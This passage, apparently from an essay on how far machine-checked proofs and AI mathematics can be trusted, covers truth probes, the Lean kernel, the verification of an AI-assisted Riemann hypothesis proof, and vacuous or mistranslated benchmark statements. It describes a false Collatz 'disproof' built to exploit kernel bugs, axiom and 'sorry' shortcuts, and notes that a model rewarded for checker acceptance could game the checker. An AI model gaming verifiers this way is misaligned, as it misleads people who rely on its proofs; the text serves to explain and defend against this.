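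Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained such probes for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". A probe trained only on sentences of this form might learn to detect whether the first number is larger rather than whether the sentence is true, so they also included sentences with "smaller than", which are false when the first number is larger. The resulting probes also worked well on a quite different subject, the English meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true by pushing its activations in the direction that the probe associated with truth, which suggests that the model uses what the probe detects.

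With a contingent statement, researchers can test whether a probe responds to truth or to something about the sentence by keeping the sentence the same and changing the fact. For example, they could give a model that accepts pictures the sentence "The lamp is on" with a picture of a lamp that is on, and then with a picture of the same lamp switched off. If the probe's answer changes, the wording can't be the reason.

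"4657 is prime" is always true, so researchers can't vary its truth while keeping the wording fixed. The words of an arithmetic statement determine whether it is true, so whatever separates true statements from false ones is a property of the words. Researchers can only change the sentence, and every such change alters something besides its truth. Switching to "4687 is prime" changes which number the sentence is about. "4657 is not prime" keeps the number but adds a negation, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier truth probes often failed on negated versions of the kinds of statement they had handled well.

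An examiner can make the sentence "7 + 5 = 14" true or false by changing the instructions about notation, but this changes what the sentence says, not the sum of seven and five. The sentence is false in ordinary notation and true in base eight, where "14" means one eight and four ones.

Researchers can at best use many kinds of change, so that no single property of the words except truth fits all of them. They also have to keep the probe simple. A powerful enough probe could work out whether 4657 is prime from the model's record of the digits, even if the model had never computed the answer, and its success would then show only that the probe can do arithmetic.

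### Whether recall can be knowledge

Most people who know that water is H₂O, or that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, learned it from teachers or books and have never established it for themselves. Many of these tests treat recall as a kind of cheating, but if someone can come to know that 4657 is prime by looking it up in a good table, it seems unfair to deny that a language model can know it from a table it has stored.

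This objection is right about knowledge, but it doesn't affect tests of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal, which excludes recall. GSM-Symbolic and First Proof test whether a system can work things out. A model that fails them may still know many theorems, just as a historian of mathematics may know theorems they could not prove. Memorising a benchmark's answer key also means that a model's score no longer predicts how it will do on anything else.

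If recall can be knowledge, the examiner still has to test how reliable it is. Training text includes textbooks that people have checked, but also jokes, mistakes and homework. For example, some mathematicians call 57, which is 3 · 19, the "Grothendieck prime", after a story that Alexander Grothendieck once gave it as an example of a prime number. A model that repeats whatever it has read most often will be right about most famous numbers, so an examiner should ask about cases where popular text is wrong. The altered theorems in *BrokenMath* test recall in a similar way, because a model that only roughly recalls the original may not notice the change.

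If the examiner suspects recall, matched false neighbours still help test whether the system is reliable in the range tested, but not whether it calculates its answers. A system with a complete table of primes up to 5,000 would give the same correct answers between 4,600 and 4,700 as a system that tries divisors. Both would deserve trust in that range, but only the system that tries divisors would deserve it above 5,000.

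### Which questions count as the same method

Deciding which other questions a method covers is a more serious difficulty, and defenders of safety face it too. The school rule for primes has a false-alarm rate of 42% or 100%, depending on which composites the examiner includes, and the rule itself doesn't settle which to include. A similar problem arose with GSM-Symbolic, where some models that seemed unable to reason turned out to have trouble with larger numbers. That counts against their method if the method is "solving word problems", but not if it is "setting out the right steps", since a person can set out the right steps and still get the multiplication wrong.

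Causal evidence from inside the model rules out some descriptions of its method but leaves more than one. If the same last-digit process is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, there is a physical reason to count the two sums as cases of one method. But a researcher can describe that process as adding last digits, as adding a 6 and a 9, or as the activity of certain neurons, and each description covers a different set of questions.

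Before testing a model, examiners can choose a range of questions that matches its intended use. A model that will mark school homework needs testing on the sums and mistakes that pupils produce. If it is reliable on those, failures on hundred-digit numbers don't matter much. The result shows only how reliable the model is on the chosen range, and anyone who wants to use it for other questions has to test it on those too.

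In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn describe a case that shows how much the verdict on a method can depend on how the method is described. Sam's calculator is broken, but a benevolent demon makes it display the correct answer every time. Changing the question will never produce an error, so Sam's method passes every test in this section. It ought to fail if the method is "consulting a broken calculator" and pass if it is "consulting a calculator that a truthful demon controls". Roland and Cogburn point out that Williamson and Pritchard both let facts outside the believer help determine the method, which makes it hard for them to leave the demon out of the description.

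Many language models now have a truthful demon of this kind, a separate program that does their arithmetic. An examiner who questions a model with access to the program is testing the two together. The results are little evidence of how reliable the same model is with the program switched off, even though its answers may sound just as confident.

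## Checking a proof by machine: the Riemann hypothesis as an example

An examiner who tests a system's method with varied questions and finds it reliable has reason to trust the system's answers. A machine-checked proof lets people trust one answer without trusting the method that led to it. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis on this basis in November 2026, a day after the release of a proof that nobody had read in full.

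### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation. In Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, every object has a type. For example, 7 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object, called a proof term, whose type is that statement. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

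Here is a complete proof in two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

In the first line, p and q stand for any two statements, h is a proof of "p and q", and the theorem is "q and p". The second line is the proof term. The kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each proof, checks it as follows:

1. By assumption, h has the type "p and q".
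2. Taking the right half of h gives a term of type q, and taking the left half gives a term of type p.
3. `And.intro` combines a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both, in that order. The whole second line therefore has the type "q and p".
4. This matches the theorem in the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had written the two halves in the other order, the term would have had the type "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel can do this without information about what p and q mean.

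Writing long terms by hand is tedious, so people use tactics, which are programs that construct terms. To prove that 4657 is prime, a user can call a tactic that does the arithmetic and produces a term for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic may fail to prove something true, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks every term wherever it came from. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing its business. A language model that writes Lean doesn't have to be trusted either, because the kernel checks its terms in the same way.

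Every proof has to start somewhere, and most formal mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, or statements accepted without proof:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- If a type has at least one member, we can choose one.
- If we group related objects and treat each group as a single object, related objects become equal, as ½ and 2/4 are the same fraction.

An author can add other axioms, including the very theorem they are supposed to prove:

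```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts this, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which authors use for a step they have not yet proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single placeholder is enough for Lean to accept everything built on it. Lean treats the placeholder as a special axiom, so one command, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, detects both problems.

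### From 17 million lines to a verdict

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. When the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, the function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

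The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November consists of 175,187 Lean files. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to such announcements, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It lists four questions to ask before believing one: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through all four on 21 November and certified the proof as correct.

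The statement came from Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics that Lean's users maintain. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how they added it, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. It takes up one line: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. Formal statements can be mistranslated or even empty, but this one is easier to check than most.

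Compiling a library this large is difficult. When Buzzard previously tried to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic, his own machine ran out of memory. He succeeded only when the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of his checks on the new proof, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

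The checkers then had to confirm that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. With so many files, an author could in principle have changed the meaning of "zeta function" without anyone noticing. Members of the community wrote a separate file, the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with a placeholder for its proof. Two independent programs compared the challenge with what Alpöge's library proves and found that the statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he had used were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. People therefore need to read very little of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the modules, shows that two files contain the whole claim and rely on the other 175,185 for its proof.

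The library proves five theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Sutherland found that all five depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out added assumptions and placeholders.

Compiling Lean code means running it, so a hostile author could include instructions that interfere with the check or delete the user's files. The checkers therefore exported the proof to a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains definitions, statements and proof terms but nothing that runs. Sutherland's log records the following results.

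| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Every module, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | The full export | Accepted it in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean, a separate kernel written in Lean | Every module, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own correctness | The full export | Accepted it in just over 3 minutes |

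An older version of con-leche could not check the export because it did not support one of the definitions. Lean's own kernel is much slower on the export, and Sutherland's run of it was still in progress on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so someone else's run had presumably finished.

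Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the modules compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted them, and that nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. He also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

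On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000. A mid-sized computer can build the 76,000-line version in an hour or two, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day, again without finding an error, and that Sutherland's checks also succeeded. The shorter proof has the same five theorems and uses the same three axioms, and many more people can afford to check it independently.

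### What happens if the kernel is wrong

All of this depends on the kernel. If a kernel accepts even one contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything:

1. Suppose the kernel has accepted a proof of some statement P and also a proof of "not P".
2. From P, "P or Q" follows, whatever Q is.
3. "Not P" rules out the first half of "P or Q", which leaves Q.

Q could be "4657 is composite", the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation. A single bad step anywhere in 17 million lines would be enough to derive any of them.

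Lean had two such flaws in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it added little to the danger because it required hostile code running alongside the kernel, where such code could already do worse. The other, more embarrassing flaw led Lean's kernel to accept a worthless "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July and which was produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if we start from any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Nanoda accepted the disproof too. According to de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers published a fix an hour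 after Gopinathan's report. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with a later version of Lean.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found the same kind of flaw in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just in Lean.

The usual protection is to use several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Lean's developers (2026) run a website where anyone can submit a kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a fault that neither would reveal alone. The Hindustan Times gives the same reason for trusting the Riemann proof, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. If a mistaken proof had a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past each of three kernels, and their faults were unrelated, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three.

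The Collatz episode shows where this calculation can go wrong. Nanoda lacked the flaw that Kumar used against Lean but had a different one. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both. The flaws were unrelated, but Kumar designed the proof around them. Independent kernels therefore protect well against honest mistakes but less well against an author trying to get a false theorem accepted. A language model can be such an author without anybody intending it, if its training rewards it whenever a checker accepts its work.

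A formally verified checker comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two of these on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, whose correctness proofs assume set theory, as most of mathematics does. Kumar helped build another, Candle, and he published his false disproof as part of the launch of a company that uses it. Verified checkers still require some trust, because they run on ordinary hardware and somebody has to check the proofs about them. But they would not share a flaw like Lean's, and fooling one takes more than finding an overlooked programming error.

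People may also notice a cheat by reading the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could find the trick. Its author still bets that within a year some false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The Riemann proof's length would have made it a good place to hide a trick, so the evidence from verified checkers matters more here than it would for a ten-page proof.

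### What the certificate shows about Claude

The checks show beyond reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but what they show about Claude depends on which kinds of ignorance they rule out.

Alpöge and Claude could not have copied the proof, because there was no earlier proof to copy. They also could not have found it by blind search. A program that listed every string in order and sent each one to the kernel would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem without understanding any mathematics. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of only 100 characters from an alphabet of 50, and even the short version of this proof has 76,000 lines. Alpöge and Claude must have had a far better way to search.

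The certificate does not show how reliable that search was, because the kernel discards the failures. Suppose a system gets a certain step right only once in a hundred attempts. If the kernel checks 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The finished proof would look the same if the system had been right the first time. Claude certainly had failures, since Anthropic had already reported an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude did not settle the question, though it found another new result.

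Claude and the kernel together are a safe method in Pritchard's sense, because they could not easily have led anyone to a false belief about a theorem. That doesn't make Claude's unchecked proofs safe. GPT-5 wrote "proofs" for false statements in *BrokenMath*, and a kernel would have rejected any formalised version of them. Newer models do better, but measuring how much better requires testing them without the kernel.

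The certificate also doesn't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed, because the proof would have passed the same checks however they had divided the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the problem, and found a substitute for one of its techniques, which does not work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

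The shorter versions are better evidence that Claude could do more than stumble on the proof. ITHome reports that Claude wrote all of their code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave it direction. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and repackaged it. In some places they needed completely new arguments. Volunteers who had only deleted unused code could shorten the proof by at most about 8%. Someone who can replace a section of a proof with a different argument presumably understands what that section was for. However, the kernel was available throughout, so this evidence too is about a system that could try again whenever it made a mistake.

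We may also learn little about a model's other judgements from its success at proving things. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz shows an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the hypothesis within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This forecast concerned a contingent matter, and one forecast is only an anecdote, but nobody could have predicted it from the certificate.

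### Knowledge from a proof nobody can survey

Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge people gain from these checks. Mathematical knowledge is traditionally considered a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't come from experience. A person can follow a proof that there are infinitely many primes without observing anything, but someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several computers accepted a file seems to be relying on observation.

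The argument began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, which mathematicians believed because they had empirical grounds for trusting the machine and its program. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem partly from experience.

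Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius named Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he announces that he has verified results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

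Simon resembles Will's guru, who told him that 4657 is prime, except that Simon has a good record. A Lean proof is less like the guru's word than Simon's announcements are, because Simon's followers have no proof to inspect. Nobody can read all 17 million lines, but anyone who learns Lean can open any file, follow any single step, and run a checker they wrote themselves.

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), accepted that trust in a computer is empirical but denied that this was new. A person who divides 4657 by nineteen primes on paper relies on having written down each remainder correctly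 and on the ink not having changed. If such reliance makes knowledge empirical, much of the mathematics done by hand was empirical too.

Human checking of long proofs can also leave doubt. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. According to Xataka, Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. The referees' review had established only that the proof was probably correct, a limitation that Tymoczko thought was distinctive of checking by computer.

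Tyler Burge gave the fullest defence of a priori knowledge from machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). By the end of a long proof, a reader no longer has the early steps in mind and relies on remembering that they were sound. Burge argued that this doesn't make the reliability of memory a premise of the proof, because memory keeps the earlier justification available without adding to it. He thought perception can play a similar part when we read or hear someone else's words, by giving us access to what they have worked out. We are entitled, on his view, to accept an intelligible statement from an apparently rational source unless we have a reason for doubt. He extended this to computers that carry out reasoning, and concluded that a person can have a priori knowledge of a theorem from a computer's proof.

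A language model is a harder case than Appel and Haken's program, because no one can say what reasoning, if any, its billions of numbers carry out. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem, because the program automated steps that people already used. They argue that a model's opacity is an obstacle to getting a priori knowledge from it in the same way. But they think that adding a proof checker makes such knowledge possible again, as long as the checker automates human ways of checking, even if the model is opaque and the proof is too long to survey.

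The Riemann proof fits this description closely. The kernel checks it with the same kinds of steps as the four it uses to check `swap`, and a person could carry out any one of them. On Duede and Davey's account, Sutherland can know a priori that the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though nobody knows exactly how Claude came up with the argument.

The Collatz episode makes this harder to accept. Burge's entitlement lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and since July everyone has had a reason to doubt what a single kernel accepts. The checkers in November compared files byte for byte, moved the proof to a format that could not run, and relied on separate programs not to share their faults, rather than simply trusting Lean's result. These look like empirical grounds for believing the result. A defender of Burge can answer that they only remove a doubt. If people confirm that they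 were sober when they did a sum, their reason for believing the answer is still the sum. This seems right for people who did the sum themselves. It is less convincing for someone whose only connection with the proof is that the programs accepted it, because without the evidence about the programs, that person has no reason left to believe it.

Whichever side is right, the knowledge at issue requires very little understanding. Someone who can read Mathlib's one-line definition and run nanoda for half an hour can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without being able to give one step of the argument. So could an AI system that did only this, if AI systems can know things at all. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports a related point from the number theorist James Maynard, that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it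 is true.

Mathematicians have started work on the explanation. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the draft proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Both also rely heavily on AI, and no independent mathematician has yet reviewed either in full.

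## Machine-checked proofs of empty or altered statements

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its formal statement is a single line that other people had written for Mathlib before the proof existed. Most formal statements are new, and language models often write them. If the translation is wrong, the kernel can correctly accept a proof of something that nobody meant to prove.

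### Hypotheses that can never hold

Most formal theorems have the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds". When the hypotheses contradict one another, a proof can derive the contradiction and then derive anything at all from it, by the same steps that make a faulty kernel so dangerous. Here the kernel isn't at fault. Consider this theorem:

*For every integer x, if x < 0 and x > 0, then 4657 is composite.*

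The theorem is vacuously true because no integer is both negative and positive, so it has no counterexamples. It gives no information about 4657, and the same proof works for a version ending "then 4657 is prime".

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) works through a less obvious case from an early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The original Olympiad problem concerns an endless word made of the letters a and b. The word is periodic, meaning that shifting it by some number of places leaves it unchanged. The smallest such number, N, is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the endless word, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

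To express that N is the smallest period, the formal version required that no natural number below N be a period. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and that makes a very short proof possible:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2 and N is at least 3. So 0 is below N, and by hypothesis 0 is not a period.
2. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word.
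3. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other, so there are at least n ubiquitous words.

A language model produced this Lean proof, which never uses the definition of a ubiquitous word. The hypothesis should rule out only the periods strictly between 0 and N, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it. Before the correction, a system that knew nothing about periodic words could have passed this problem, so the check was a trivial verification even though the kernel worked correctly.

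### Other ways for a statement to go wrong

Contradictory hypotheses are only one of several common defects.

| Defect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous hypotheses | No number below N, including 0, is a period | Any conclusion is provable |
| A conclusion that says nothing | "There is an x such that True" | Provable in one step |
| A concept defined as always true | The file defines "solvable" as True | Everything counts as solvable |
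| A missing condition | 997 points in a plane, which may coincide | The theorem is false |
| A missing part of the conclusion | An inequality, without the question of when the two sides are equal | The theorem is easier than the problem |
| An arithmetic convention | 4 − 24 + 180 comes to 180 | A right answer becomes wrong |

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, so it may become false. The problem about 997 points asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. Without the hypothesis that the points are distinct, all 997 could be in the same place, and there would be only one midpoint. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a theorem weaker, so it can become trivial. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that groups of a certain size have a special kind of subgroup for some prime p. The formal version omits the word "prime", so p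 = 1 satisfies it.

The arithmetic conventions come from Lean's rule that a function must return something for every input. Subtraction of natural numbers can't return a negative number, so it stops at zero, and 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives zero. These conventions are harmless to people who know about them, but they can change the meaning of a formula that looks right. One problem is to find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean's natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180 and the theorem that day 2 is the answer is false.

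### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such defects and ran them on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. For example, 1,518 concern a division where nothing guarantees that the divisor isn't zero, and 796 concern a subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at zero. When the researchers checked 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand, 42 were real problems.

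The evidence is much stronger for 398 findings, because a computer can certify the defect, for instance by checking a counterexample. But 199 of these are places where a single benchmark, ProverBench, assumes something as an axiom, and 79 are counterexamples. Seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, miniF2F, so one bad statement can be counted several times. The totals show that defects are common enough to matter, but dividing the totals by the number of problems doesn't give an error rate.

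Defective statements can lower scores on a benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified defects, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two small proving models. Both models scored 0 out of 20 on the defective versions. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The defective statements were unprovable, so even a perfect prover would have scored zero, and it would have got no credit for recognising that a statement was false.

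Corrections can also lower pass rates. When the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, pass rates fell because the corrections had restored parts of the problems that the original left out. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found both effects in the 488 competition problems of miniF2F. They corrected more than 300 formal statements and found 16 problems that were unprovable as stated. After the corrections, leading provers did better on the problems that had been unprovable and much worse on those that had been greatly simplified.

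Impossible statements lower a prover's score and trivial ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a prover can solve 40% of properly stated problems, and a benchmark of 100 contains 10 impossible statements and 7 trivial ones. The prover solves about 33 of the other 83 and all 7 trivial ones, so it scores about 40, as it would on a sound benchmark, even though 17 of the problems don't measure its ability.

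### How often language models write empty statements

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had several language models translate all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, leaving out the proofs. They then searched the results for eleven suspicious patterns. The table gives the counts for four of these patterns and the share of each model's statements that matched any of the eleven.

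| | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 31B | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Qwen3.6 35B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is just "True" | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| The conclusion only claims that something exists | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
| A hypothesis is just "True" | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A concept is defined as "True" | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statements written | 4,679 | 3,858 | 2,334 | 3,340 | 2,009 |
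| Share matching any pattern | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

The weakest model often wrote a conclusion that was obviously empty. GPT-5's 14 empty definitions are harder to notice, because the theorem itself looks normal and the fault is in a definition somewhere above it.

These percentages are low because the search finds only crude failures. Lee and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each file matched its exercise, and it rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files faithful. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could read Lean's error messages and try again. It produced a file that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises, but the judge rated only 51.2% of its files faithful. Nobody calibrated the judge against experts, so its percentages are rough, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that a file can compile and still be a poor translation.

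### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, and mathematicians have been translating them into Lean. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the formal version of problem 124 on its own. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof.

Aristotle's theorem is a true, non-vacuous statement with a real proof, and a kernel check gives us as much reason to believe it as it does for any other theorem. But the proof is little evidence that the system could solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians, because they had been working on a harder one. The same project exposed other mistakes, such as a condition attached to the wrong variable in problem 480. A prover is therefore quite a good tool for finding bad statements, provided people treat a surprisingly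 short proof as a reason to reread the theorem.

### Putting an unknown statement in place of the goal

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a mechanical test for contradictory hypotheses. It requires a finished proof.

1. Replace the theorem's conclusion with a new symbol, Q, about which Lean has no information.
2. Leave the hypotheses and the proof as they are, and compile again.
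3. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. The most likely reason is that the hypotheses contradict one another.

The two-line theorem `swap` fails to compile after this change, as it should, because its proof has the type "q and p" and Lean can't match that with Q. The short proof of the CombiBench problem still compiles because it derives a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Q.

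Engineers who verify computer chips have used a similar idea since the 1990s. A specification might require a chip to answer every request. A chip that can never receive a request satisfies this requirement, so a verification program will report success. A vacuity checker replaces part of the specification, such as the part about answering, with something false. If the chip still passes, that part made no difference to the result.

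Mei and Douglas developed their test after a mistake in their own project, a Lean version of a standard reference work on mathematical functions. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The reference work lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed they could be listed by increasing real part. No such list exists, because some of these zeros have positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none has the smallest real part and none can come first.

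The proof of this theorem compiled. Language models that compared the Lean version with the original classified it as faithful, as did every rival method in the experiment, and only the test with Q flagged a problem. This result is less impressive because Mei and Douglas designed the test after a review of the proof had revealed the contradiction.

The test examines one proof, so it can miss a vacuous theorem whose proof depends on the form of the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is "A and B", and the proof first splits it into A and B, then derives each half from the same contradiction. When Q replaces the conclusion, there is nothing to split, so the proof doesn't compile and the test doesn't flag the theorem. The test also misses empty conclusions. To catch those, Mei and Douglas check whether a one-step proof is enough, but some good theorems also have one-step proofs. On a set of 617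 research-level statements, 8 of the 12 alarms from their vacuity checks were false.

### Constructing an example

A more direct way to rule out a contradiction is to construct something that satisfies all the hypotheses and have Lean check it. For the CombiBench problem, we could take n = 1 and the word that repeats "aab" forever, whose smallest period is 3. We would then have to prove that 0 is not a period of this word. No such proof exists, so we would find the mistake before anybody tried to prove the theorem.

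A single example can be easy to find and still mislead, however. If a theorem is meant to cover all numbers but its hypotheses hold only for 0, then 0 is an example and the theorem still establishes almost nothing. Examples can also be very hard to construct. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture in geometry, that all the curved spaces of a certain type belong to a known family, the Wolf spaces. The paper has a partial formal version, about 240,000 lines of Lean that rely on around 500 new definitions and take up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses.

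The Wolf spaces would be the natural examples, but constructing them in Lean would have been a large project, so the team left it for later. They acknowledge that, without an example, their definitions might describe no space at all, in which case the theorem would apply to nothing. One of the 17 assumed results might also be false as written, and then nobody could ever satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule out only the first possibility.

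The evidence against both is indirect. At an earlier stage, when the proof relied on 48 results from the literature, the team had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to refute one of them or to prove a stronger result than they thought possible. It didn't prove a stronger result, but it found that two of the 48 were wrong. The team had correctly translated one from a published source that was itself wrong, and had mistranslated the other. They fixed both, and later shortened the list by proving many of the assumed results in Lean. Daura Serrano and colleagues think an undetected error is now no more likely than an error in their written proof. That may be fair, but two errors in 48 results also show how easily such errors get in.

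### Searching for counterexamples

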